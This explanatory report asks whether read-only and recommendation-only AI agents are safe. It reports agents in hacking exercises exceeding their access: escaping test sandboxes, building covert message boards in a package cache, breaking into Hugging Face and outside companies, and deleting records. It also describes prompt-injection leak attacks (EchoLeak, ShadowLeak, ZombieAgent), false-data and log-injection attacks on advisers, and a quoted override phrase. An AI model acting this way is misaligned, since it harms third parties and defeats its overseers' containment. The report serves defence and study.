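# Read-only AI agents and whether recommendation-only systems are safe

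## What does it mean to limit an AI agent to reading and recommending?

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over several steps, using software tools. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce text. The model alone can only produce text, which the tools turn into operations such as web searches, database queries, emails and payments. Many organisations limit their agents to reading data and recommending what to do, and leave every action to a person.

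Writers disagree about how much independence the word "agent" implies. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, reserves it for systems that pursue goals "with little to no human oversight", which would exclude most systems that only advise. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, acknowledges that there is no consensus and counts searching the web as an action. The broader usage fits better here because an agent that only reads can still direct its own work, using the result of one search to choose the next. Stanford University's *AI Security Framework (AISF)* uses this ability to adjust later steps to earlier results to distinguish an agent from a system that gives one response to one input.

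A company limits an agent's tools through credentials, the digital keys that other software checks before it obeys a request. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for managing what office agents may do, lists 15 permissions, each matching a type of credential that a company can issue. Reading and writing tickets in the work tracker Jira require separate permissions. An agent with only the reading credential can still produce a command to delete a ticket, but Jira will reject it. Much of the limit's appeal is that it holds even when the model behaves badly, provided that the company has issued the right credentials.

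### The steps of authority

An agent's authority can grow by steps. The table follows an imaginary assistant for a company's IT staff up all five.

| Step | What the system does | The IT assistant at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from memory | Replies from what the model learned in training, without tools | Explains what usually makes laptops lose their network connection |
| Reads live data | Looks up current information through tools | Finds that 40 laptops dropped off the network after last night's update |
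| Recommends | Proposes a course of action that someone else must carry out | Advises a technician to undo the update |
| Acts after approval | Prepares an action, waits for a yes, then carries it out | Shows the command and runs it when the technician clicks "approve" |
| Acts alone | Carries out the action without asking | Undoes the update and reports afterwards |

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working platform for scientific computing that offers the top three steps as settings. At "assist", the agent answers questions and proposes changes, and the user applies them. At "approve", the default, the agent works freely inside the user's own project but must ask before riskier operations. At "autopilot", it never asks for approval. The default setting lets the agent read logs and documentation without approval, so it can diagnose faults quickly.

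Recommending and acting after approval both require a person to say yes, but only in the second case can the agent make changes itself. *PegasusAI Studio* makes the agent ask before it writes anywhere outside the user's workflow and data directories, because an unprompted write to the wrong file could alter the agent's own permission settings. The approval requirement is itself a setting, so an agent with write access may be able to change it in a way that a recommendation-only agent can't.

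Requiring human approval may add little safety. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They point out that if an agent can earn money on its own after one simple approval, its risks are similar to those of an agent that needs no approval. They also ask how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping". The same problem can arise with an agent that only recommends. If a technician pastes every suggested command into a live system without reading it, the agent is in effect acting on that system, only more slowly.

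### Two limits that can come apart

"Read-only" limits an agent's tools, while "recommendation-only" limits who executes a decision, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A read-only agent's tools let it look things up but not change anything. A recommendation-only system, or adviser, outputs advice that someone else must carry out. The recipient is the person or other AI agent who gets the advice and decides whether to act on it.

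IMDA similarly separates an agent's "action-space", which includes whether it can read or also write, from its autonomy, which depends partly on how closely a human is involved. Feng and colleagues treat agency and autonomy as properties that can be adjusted separately. Their example is an agent that has very little agency, because it can call only a calculator, but a good deal of autonomy, because it runs all day in the background with nobody watching.

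The same thing can happen with the IT assistant, with more at stake. Suppose it watches for stolen passwords. Normally it can only read and recommend. It reads the login records and tells a technician when an account looks stolen, and the technician decides whether to lock it. Now suppose the company connects the assistant's verdict to a script that locks every account it flags. The assistant is still read-only, because its tools have not changed. But it no longer only recommends, because nobody reviews its verdict before the account is locked. A batch of false alarms could lock half the staff out of their email, even though the assistant has no credentials to change anything.

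The company could just as easily build the reverse case. It removes the script and gives the assistant a test server, where the assistant can rewrite settings and restart programs to try out a new login rule before proposing it. A technician must still apply the rule to the live system. The assistant now has write tools, so it is not read-only, but it still delivers only advice. Its safety depends on how well the company has separated the test server from everything else, a property of its tools that the word "recommendation" does not describe.

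An agent's recommendations may also go to another AI. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as "human or AI", and IMDA gives a supply-chain example in which one agent invents an inventory figure and agents further along order too much or too little stock because of it. The first agent could cause this without being able to place orders itself. Limiting an agent to recommendations is therefore a weaker assurance than it sounds unless one knows who or what receives them.

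### Why the limit looks safe

The case for limiting an AI agent to reading and recommending starts from the sound intuition that users have time to reconsider advice before acting on it. A caption in Roy Ka-Wei Lee's article in Singapore's *Straits Times*, *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026), reads: "If a chatbot gives us a poor recommendation, we can ignore it." An assistant that acts might disclose sensitive information before its user notices a misunderstanding.

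Security guidance also favours limiting agents' access. Stanford University's *Responsible Agentic AI* tells staff and students to choose read-only access "unless write access is truly necessary", and warns that when agents can act, their failures are no longer just "bad text". The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, states that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. In one of its scenarios, a malicious insider asks a patching agent with broad write access to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the evidence. With read-only tools, it could at most have suggested deleting the logs, and someone would have had to agree first.

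Stanford's *Know Your Risks* sorts AI systems into three tiers according to what they can do, what data they touch and what decisions they influence. Read-only actions ("search, retrieve, summarize, cite") are a mark of the low tier, as are low-risk data, purely informational use inside the university and results that are easy to reverse. The moderate tier covers systems that analyse internal business data and inform internal decisions, such as budget forecasting models. These need accuracy testing and a way to escalate problems to a human. The high tier covers tool calls that affect sensitive data, actions that are hard to undo and agents that work across the university's main record systems without oversight.

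Stanford University does not treat the absence of write access as enough to make a system low-risk. It ranks a budget forecast above a search tool, partly because the forecast informs decisions, even though it changes no records and sends no email. Its high-tier examples include medical diagnosis aids and student admissions screening alongside the management of critical infrastructure, though a diagnosis aid ordinarily gives an opinion that a doctor then acts on. The diagnosis example is weaker evidence than it looks, because Stanford also considers data sensitivity when assigning tiers, and a diagnosis aid handles health records.

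Likewise, the university's AI Security Framework requires a fresh classification when an agent gains new tool calls or write permissions, or when its use case changes. The second trigger covers changes that a permissions check would miss. For example, staff who bought a tool to look up policies might later rely on it to decide whose grant application goes forward, without any change to its credentials.

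### From bad advice to harm

That a recipient can ignore poor advice is true of nearly all advice, and it leaves open how often recipients do. The path from an adviser to damage has four factors:

**expected harm = number of recommendations × chance that one is bad × adoption rate of bad ones × damage from each**

Here, a recommendation is bad if carrying it out would do damage, and the adoption rate is the share of bad recommendations that recipients carry out. The last factor is the average damage from each bad recommendation they carry out.

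Suppose, using invented numbers, that the IT assistant makes 2,000 recommendations a month and 1% of them, or 20, are bad. If technicians carry out half of the bad ones and each costs $500 to repair, the expected harm is $5,000 a month. An agent that made the same choices and acted alone would carry out all 20 and cause $10,000 of harm, so the human check halves the harm. If technicians instead carry out nine in ten of the bad recommendations, the harm is $9,000 and the check prevents only $1,000 of it. If the company, reassured by the limit, extends the assistant to 10,000 recommendations a month, the expected harm is $25,000 even when technicians stop half the bad ones. That is more than the $10,000 the smaller system would have caused acting alone.

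Limiting an agent to recommendations does not by itself change any of the four factors. Removing its write tools does not make the model more accurate or stop people from consulting it more often. Wiping a server destroys the same data whether an agent does it directly or a technician does it on bad advice. The limit does add a recipient who may refuse. Whether that lowers the adoption rate of bad advice depends on the recipient, and people often accept advice that is wrong.

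A company that logs only how often its staff accept recommendations cannot tell how often they accept bad ones. If the technicians carry out 1,980 of the 2,000 recommendations, their adoption rate is 99% whether they turned down exactly the 20 bad ones or turned down 20 good ones and carried out every bad one. A high adoption rate is therefore not enough to show that they trust the agent blindly.

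Some bad recommendations come from ordinary error, but others can come from a compromised adviser, one whose advice serves an aim other than the recipient's. An attacker, the adviser's owner or its training can compromise it. One method is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that an AI reads so that the AI treats the text as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate names emails and web search results as places where such text can appear, and a read-only agent might well be assigned to read both.

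Automation bias is a recipient's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. IMDA says it is strongest when the system has performed reliably in the past. That makes it hard to correct, because a good record is also the best reason to use an adviser.

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses the term to cover both rational persuasion, which appeals to reason and evidence, and manipulation, which gets around a person's reasoning, often covertly. Definitions of manipulation differ over how much the covertness matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that the target lack full awareness or understanding, while the 2024 paper stresses the exploiting of mental shortcuts and biases. A false deadline that hurries a buyer who half sees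 through it fits the second description better than the first. Honest argument can also cause harm, because an adviser with incomplete information can reason well and still lead its recipient to a bad decision. These distinctions matter more as the adviser gets better at arguing, up to the limiting case of an oracle, a highly capable AI that can only answer questions.

Correlated error is harder to see in the formula. It occurs when many decisions rely on one source of advice and repeat the same mistake at once. If each bad recommendation does the same damage, twenty in one morning can have the same expected loss as twenty over a month, but the company may be able to absorb them only when they are spread out. If the failures also make each other worse, each one does more damage.

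The formula covers only harm that results when a recipient acts on the agent's advice. An agent with access to confidential files can also leak them, even if nobody follows its advice.

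## Which risks does read-only access remove, and which does it let through?

Read-only access prevents harms that require the agent to change something. An agent with read-only credentials cannot delete a customer database, pay a false invoice or install faulty software on a company's servers. Read-only access does much less to prevent leaks, because reading often involves sending a request to someone else's computer, and that request can contain private data. It also does not improve the agent's advice.

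### The case for least privilege

Least privilege is a long-standing security rule that gives each person or program only the access its task requires. Its main advantage is that nobody has to foresee how the program will go wrong. An agent's credentials limit what it can do directly, and a company can list what they permit even though it can't list every way a language model might misread a request. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from six agencies, follows similar reasoning. It advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency (quoted by TinyFish). When CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies among the six, announced the guidance, it named privilege escalation, in which a program gains more access than its owner granted, as one of the new risks.

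Stanford University requires human approval for external communications, permission changes, publishing, spending, deletions, deployments and updates to its main record systems. Read-only credentials block nearly all of these, so nobody has to judge case by case whether an action is serious enough to need approval. External communication is the exception, since even a web search sends a message to an outside computer.

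Leaving execution to a person also gives the company time to check the advice. If the advice turns out badly, the company knows who decided to follow it and can ask why.

How much that person contributes depends on what they can see. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts in Valencia, argues that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure for raising problems. A recommendation-only system guarantees only the first, the power to intervene in the decision, because the advice has no effect until the person acts on it. Jenkins and colleagues warn that a supervisor may see only the final output when the important event happened earlier, while the agent was calling a tool or retrieving a document.

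### What agents did with the power to run code

The strongest recent evidence for limiting agents to read-only access comes from an incident involving agents without that limit. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills by asking agents to exploit software flaws and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere, breaking into OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

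Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. According to a technical report from OpenAI, by 13 July agents had run code on 41 of the machines that serve Hugging Face's datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, an alert from OpenAI's monitoring exposed the attack.

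In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other break-ins, all of which happened during hacking exercises. Its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped once it concluded they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it found no way to abort its task.

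These attacks required powers that a recommendation-only system does not have. OpenAI's test computers gave agents a command line, Python, a browser and a tool for installing software. Anthropic's models worked for 10 to 34 hours at a stretch, with no human input between actions. A model with equally poor judgement but only a search tool for company documents could at most have recommended such steps.

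The bulk download is a partial exception because copying is a form of reading. Claude Opus 4.7 had to break in only because it had no permission to read the data. Many office assistants have such permission from the start.

The incidents are poor evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would behave this way, because both companies had asked the models to hack and had switched off safeguards that protect their public products. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack. The incidents do show how much damage an agent can do once it has the tools, and therefore how much a working limit can prevent.

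### Limits that did not hold

Both companies had intended to limit the agents more tightly than they did. Anthropic told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and stating a limit in a prompt does not enforce it. Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the test computers had been cut off as planned. That supports using technical limits, but the error also shows how easily one can be missing without anyone noticing. A company can test its own read-only limit by trying to delete a dummy record with the agent's credentials.

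OpenAI's failure was harder to spot. It intended most of its agents to work in isolation and many to have no internet access. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them download it from Artifactory, a storage service for software packages. In May 2026, agents began leaving notes for one another there, using the shared credentials OpenAI had issued for downloads and without exploiting any flaw.

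After agents overloaded the service in early July, OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared credential from new work and restricted the requests agents could make. The tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had built another message board, this time from the names of folders in the service's cache, its store of recently fetched files. Wijk and colleagues found that agents could create those folders with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, so permission to download packages also let agents write to the cache.

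The agents also reached the internet through the package service. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect directly. The agent then exploited flaws in the package service, which had its own internet connection. To know what a read-only agent can affect, an organisation therefore has to examine the agent's permissions and the services that handle its requests.

OpenAI has since promised more isolated test computers and tighter internet restrictions. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Their doubt is about agents that can run code, whereas an agent with three fixed lookup tools has far fewer places to search for a flaw.

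### How reading sends data out

A read-only agent can leak information without changing anything, even when no attacker is involved. To read a web page, it has to send a request to a computer that someone else controls. When the agent runs a search, the address in that request often includes the search words, and the server may well keep a record of them. If the IT assistant searches the web for a network fault "at the Leeds office after last night's update", the search company learns that the Leeds office has a fault.

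An attacker can use prompt injection to steal private information through a read-only agent. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how planted text can lead the model to request a web address that belongs to the attacker and contains the private information. The attacker then reads the information in the server's log. The request may happen in the background, and the agent's visible answer may contain nothing sensitive. A permissions check would still class the whole exchange as reading.

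An agent without any web tool can still leak data through its answers. If an answer includes an image stored on an outside server, the program that displays the answer has to fetch the image, and the image's address can carry private details to that server. An app that automatically previews links can cause the same leak. An ordinary link is somewhat safer because nothing leaves until the user clicks it, but a user who trusts the assistant has little reason to hesitate.

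Some assistants also save notes about a user for use in later conversations. Saving a note is a write, though a company that checks only its own databases and email system may not count it as one. An attacker who plants a note can use it to leak data or slant the assistant's advice in every later conversation.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, a programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", has a short test for the danger. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three capabilities in one agent:

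- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

The combination is dangerous because a language model receives everything as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from those a stranger has placed in an email. If an agent has all three capabilities, the stranger can use the email to make the agent find private data and send it out.

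A read-only agent can have all three. The first two are kinds of reading, and a web request or a displayed image can supply the third. The IT assistant has all three if it reads staff login records, reads support emails that anyone can send, and searches the web for known faults. Removing any one breaks the combination but makes the assistant less useful. Without the login records, it cannot tell which laptops dropped off the network. Without outside emails, it misses customers' reports, and without live web access, it may not know about a fault that the laptop's maker announced that morning.

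Many companies would rather keep all three and filter out malicious text. Willison objects that a filter advertised as stopping 95% of attacks would get a failing grade in web security. If a filter misses one attack in 20, and its misses are independent, an attacker who sends 20 differently worded emails has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. With 50 emails, the chance is 92%. Real misses are probably not independent, since a filter that catches one wording will often catch similar ones, but emails cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker can keep trying.

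### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

Two cases from 2025 show the trifecta in products that mainly read and answer. The first, EchoLeak, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Copilot could read an employee's emails and files but could not send email on its own. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct in *EchoLeak* how researchers at the security firm Aim Labs made it leak data anyway.

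The attack began when someone outside the company sent an employee an email worded like ordinary business. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved that email along with internal documents. Text planted in the email led Copilot to put confidential information in the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software then fetched the image automatically, sending the information to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

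Copilot's inability to send email made the attack harder. Aim Labs had to get past a filter for planted instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of approved websites. If Copilot could have sent messages freely, Aim Labs might not have had to get past the link filter or the website list. Read-only access therefore reduces leakage even where it fails to prevent it, because it limits data to narrower channels that a maker can find and close.

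Microsoft received the report in early 2025 and fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, before public disclosure in June. Customers didn't need to do anything, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against them. Reddy and Gujral describe later changes that strip embedded images and certain links from incoming outside content, and an option to keep outside emails away from Copilot in some contexts. That option applies least privilege to reading. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the flaw's severity score was 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

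Willison lists 14 examples of this type of attack that predate EchoLeak, in products from several companies, dating from April 2023 to February 2025. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate EchoLeak's novelty when they call it the first real-world attack of its type.

The second case, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's deep research tool, which searches the web or a user's inbox and writes a detailed report. The tool is close to a pure adviser, since the user sees only the report. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* describes how researchers at the security firm Radware hid instructions in an email. When the user asked the agent to summarize the inbox, it read the hidden text, collected personal details and requested a web address that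 contained them. The attack succeeded every time in the researchers' repeated controlled tests.

In EchoLeak the employee's own software fetched the image, but in ShadowLeak the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's company had no record of it on its own network. Jenkins and colleagues describe this difficulty. An employee could check every line of the finished report and still miss the leak, because it happened while the agent was gathering material.

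Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August. Radware had not seen anyone exploit it. That is only partly reassuring, because a company can't easily report an attack that leaves no trace on its side. The two cases show that such leaks are possible, but they don't show how common they are.

### Closing the routes out

In 2026, Radware demonstrated an attack called ZombieAgent, which got round the protection that OpenAI had added after ShadowLeak. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* reports that the attack could also save malicious rules in ChatGPT's memory, so the attacker didn't need to send a second email. The researcher behind ZombieAgent said in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* that a single theft could become a continuing leak of every conversation.

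In June, the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a chain of three flaws in the search function of Microsoft's Copilot. The Next Web reports that one click on a genuine Microsoft link could have exposed a user's emails, calendar entries and files. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, records another leak through a specially made link. Microsoft patched that flaw in August.

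OpenAI responded in January 2026 by changing which addresses an agent may open without asking. It keeps an index of public web pages, compiled without access to any user's conversations. An agent may automatically load any address in the index, because an address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. For other addresses, the agent must try a different site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted websites, partly because a trusted site can redirect a visitor elsewhere and because frequent false alarms would teach people to click through warnings without thinking.

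In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presented a stricter setting for people who handle sensitive data, such as executives and security teams. In this mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The setting also turns off deep research, even though that tool's only visible output is a report. OpenAI evidently does not consider read-only access a sufficient safeguard for these users.

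OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* advises administrators on which connected apps to allow. Reading through a trusted app carries less risk of leakage than writing through it, because reading changes nothing that an outsider might see. OpenAI recommends against both reading and writing through an untrusted app. It also acknowledges that the Lockdown Mode setting cannot guarantee against leaks and leaves ChatGPT's memory unchanged. Blocking leaks does not protect the user's decisions, because text planted in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong.

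For an adviser, least privilege should also limit what it can read. Stanford University names data leakage as the primary risk of assistants that work for one individual, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT. For agents that run internal workflows, often with elevated privileges, it names privileged action at scale. Removing an assistant's write access therefore addresses only the lesser of these risks if the assistant can still read everything its user can. According to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the joint guidance from the six agencies recommends never giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data, and using them only for low-risk tasks. Organisations may find that advice hard to follow, given the economic pressure to let agents do more.

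A leak can also be harder to undo than a deletion. A company with good backups can restore a deleted record within hours, but it cannot take back a customer list that an outsider has seen. An agent that can read such a list and open any web address could leak it without write permission.

The table sets out what read-only access does about each kind of harm.

| Harm | Effect of read-only access | Reason |
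|---|---|---|
| Alteration by the agent, such as deletions, payments and deployments | **Blocks**, if the limit is enforced | Other systems reject the agent's write commands, though a download service may accept writes that nobody intended |
| Alteration by a person who follows the agent's advice | **Leaves** | The person has the credentials that the agent lacks |
| Leakage of private data | **Reduces** | The agent cannot email or publish files, but web requests, images and links can still carry data out |
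| Bad decisions | **Leaves** | The agent's mistakes, and the effects of any planted text, still reach the recipient |

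## How can an adviser be compromised if it has no power to act?

An attacker who cannot make a read-only agent change anything can try to alter its advice so that a person with the right credentials makes the change. An adviser can be compromised through what it reads, what it has saved from earlier conversations, its owner's instructions or the preferences it acquired in training.

The table sorts the routes by who does the steering and applies each to the IT assistant.

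| Who or what steers | How | What the IT assistant might do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider, through what the adviser reads | Plants instructions, or supplies false or one-sided material | Blames an outage on the wrong program because of a false entry in an error log | Planted instructions appear on live web pages; false data has worked in tests |
| An outsider, through its memory | Gets it to save a note that affects later conversations | Puts one supplier's laptops first every time | Companies have tried this on real users, with unknown effect on their choices |
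| Its owner or a sponsor | Gives it an aim that users do not see | Steers technicians towards the owner's paid support plan | Expert warnings |
| Its training | Leaves it with a preference or aim that nobody requested | Favours well-known brands whatever the office needs | Consistent preferences in tests |

### Planted instructions and one-sided evidence

The simplest way to compromise an adviser is to plant an instruction in the text it reads. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) collects examples from live web pages. One tells AI readers to write a positive review and recommendation for an Excel tutorial. Another poses as an extra rule for assistants that fill in job applications. Others look more like pranks or protests, including one that tells the AI to delete itself. These examples show that people have tried to plant instructions, but assistants may well have ignored them.

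An outsider can also skew advice without giving instructions or making false statements. Suppose a technician asks the IT assistant whether to replace the company's backup software, and a search returns five accurate articles that all describe the software's failures. Neither a filter for planted instructions nor a fact-checker would flag any of them.

Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, proposes a test for this weakness. The tester gives an agent five documents that lean one way, then a mirrored set that leans the other, and measures how far six later decisions shift. Such an imbalance might come from a rival who floods the web with bad reviews, or from the way a search engine ranks pages. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* reports that biases easily sway agents that choose among papers under review, products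 or job applicants.

### False market data

False data can be harder to catch than a planted instruction, because the adviser can do exactly what its user asked and still give bad advice. In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI agents that recommend shares. They ran ten investors' 23-turn dialogues with a financial adviser twice, once with accurate market data and once with corrupted data. At each turn, the agent looked up ten companies, could read the news, and shortlisted three to five shares to suit the investor's tolerance for risk.

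In the accurate data, each share had a risk score from 1 (defensive) to 5 (speculative). The corrupted data replaced every score *r* with 6 − *r*, so a 5 became a 1. It also shrank the price swings of risky shares and enlarged those of safe ones to match the false scores. It included three invented headlines that supported the false scores, and it added a very risky fund to the list with a score of 1.

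One investor had debts, wanted a steady income and could tolerate little risk. Given accurate data, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept only shares with a score of 2 or less and recommended Verizon, Procter & Gamble, Linde and ExxonMobil. When the data was corrupted, the agent reasoned equally well and applied the same rule, but it recommended Simon Property, 3M and Amazon, which each had a true score of 4.

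The later version of the study, *Sell Me This Stock*, covers eight models. When the data was corrupted, their recommendations were too risky for the investor in 65% to 99% of turns, depending on the model. In the first version, the range was 65% to 93% across seven models.

These figures make the attack look more powerful than it was. In the first version, the agents recommended something too risky in 46% to 78% of turns even with accurate data, partly because they had only ten shares to choose from and one unsuitable share failed the whole turn. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, corruption raised the proportion from 78% to 93%. A measure that also counts how far each choice exceeded the investor's limit rose across the models, so the corruption did make the advice worse.

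The attacker in this test also had unusually broad control over the scores, the price figures and the news. Planting a misleading headline is probably much easier than altering a market data feed. When Wu and colleagues corrupted only the headlines, Claude's recommendations changed noticeably, but the proportion of turns with an unsuitable stock rose only from 78.3% to 78.7%.

### Why the quality score hardly moved

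A company that monitored its adviser with a standard quality score would have had little warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.744 with accurate data and 0.723 with corrupted data, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The score, NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), is higher when an agent puts relevant products near the top of its list. In its simple form, it adds up the products' relevance grades, with less weight for lower places, and divides the total by that of the best possible list.

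An example with invented numbers shows how such a score can stay the same while the advice becomes harmful. An adviser must choose two of four funds for a cautious investor. Funds A and B are safe, while C and D are speculative. A and C each have a relevance grade of 3, and B and D each have a grade of 2. The score gives first place a weight of 1 and second place a weight of 0.63.

- The best possible total comes from the two funds with a grade of 3: 3 + 0.63 × 3 = 4.89.
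- With accurate data, the adviser lists A, then B: 3 + 0.63 × 2 = 4.26, a score of 0.87.
- With corrupted data, it lists C, then D: 3 + 0.63 × 2 = 4.26, again a score of 0.87.

Both funds on the corrupted list are wrong for this investor, but the grades measure general appeal, not risk. When Wu and colleagues added a penalty for unsuitable products, the agents' scores with corrupted data fell to between 51% and 74% of their scores with accurate data. A company can add the same penalty to its own tests if it has a trustworthy record of which products are risky.

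### Why the agents did not object

In the first version of the study, no agent openly questioned the data in any of 1,563 corrupted turns. When the agents quoted a risk score that the attack had changed, they gave the false number 80% of the time. In the later version, with 1,840 turns, Claude Sonnet detected the corruption in about 2% of its turns, but this never changed its recommendation. In one kind of case, Claude noted in its reasoning that a score of 1 seemed to mean high risk, but the false price figures outweighed the doubt.

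Agents trust this data partly because designers tell them to rely on their tools rather than on what the model learned in training, which makes them less likely to invent facts. An agent that follows this instruction closely will also rely on false data when a tool returns it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described high-risk shares as safe or suitable for cautious investors in 69% of the relevant turns, compared with 14% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that greater ability caused the difference.

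*Sell Me This Stock* reports that asking an agent to check its own work failed because the check used the same corrupted data. Comparing the data with the model's existing knowledge detected the corruption much more reliably. On one leading model, this method flagged corruption in 99% to 100% of turns, yet the recommendations were no more suitable than before. Adding a warning to the agent's input is therefore not enough. The paper recommends checking suitability against a data source the agent cannot influence.

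### A false diagnosis in an error log

An outsider may find it easier to supply false data to an agent that manages computers, because software logs its errors, often with whatever the user typed. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits these logs. The attacker sends a company's public website a faulty request containing a short, false explanation of a fault and a harmful "fix". The website logs the error, including the attacker's text. An agent that later investigates the fault reads the log and proposes the fix, which might be to return a program to an old version with a known security hole. The attacker needs no password and no knowledge of which agent the company uses.

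Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials on three test applications, using two agent designs, two OpenAI models and three kinds of harmful fix. The agents adopted the attacker's fix in 90% of trials. The rate was 97% for a social network and 82% for a hotel booking service. The hotel service's records kept only the web address of each request and garbled the attacker's text. GPT-4.1 adopted the fix in 84% of trials, compared with 96% for the older GPT-4o. Both models are old as of late 2026, so current ones may adopt such fixes less often.

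The attack worked because it looked like help with the agent's task. When the researchers replaced the false diagnosis with ten standard planted commands, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, none succeeded, and the agent identified the text as malicious in just over half of those trials. Of three detectors built to catch planted commands, Microsoft's and Meta's missed all the false diagnoses, and DataSentinel caught 15%.

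The agents also made the false diagnosis more convincing. They often added true details they had looked up themselves, such as the exact version of the server software. A technician who checked that detail would have found it correct, and might have trusted the rest of the diagnosis.

No human operator took part in the trials. Pasquini and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the agent proposed the attacker's fix. Another language model judged whether the fixes matched, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand. They designed the attack for companies where a person carries out the fix as well as for fully automatic ones. They expect the added details to help a bad fix get past human review, which is plausible but untested. The 90% figure measures how often an attacked agent gives bad advice. How often people would follow that advice is unknown.

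### A filter for logs

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, relies on the regular format of logs. Before a company deploys its agent, it sends its own application many requests containing a unique marker, then searches the logs for that marker to learn which parts of an entry an outsider can fill in. AIOpsShield replaces those parts with neutral labels before the agent reads them, so a username containing a false diagnosis becomes something like "User#12". The original log stays intact for human staff.

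None of the attacks succeeded when the researchers repeated them with the filter in place. The filter made little difference when there was no attacker. Across 12 tasks with genuine or simulated faults, each run three times, the agent succeeded 18 times without the filter and 17 times with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

The filter can fail if the company overlooks a place where outsiders' text enters the logs, or if an entry is too irregular for the filter to recognise. It also doesn't stop an attacker from tampering with the agent's tools. Its greatest limitation is that it suits only tasks that don't require the agent to read outsiders' text. An agent can usually diagnose a server fault without knowing what a stranger typed as a username, but an assistant that summarises customers' emails has to read them.

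### When a second look helps

Tools can return false results even without an attacker, for example because of a conversion bug or an outdated description of the data. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, September 2026) tested how data-analysis agents cope with such errors. Tao and Yin asked agents 118 questions about small tables and altered the tools' results but left the tables correct. In one example, a tool reports $450,000 in revenue under the wrong shop's name. The amount is plausible and no error message appears.

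Across three software frameworks, the agents answered 92% to 99% of questions correctly when they received accurate results and 59% to 67% when they received false ones. Accuracy fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the framework.

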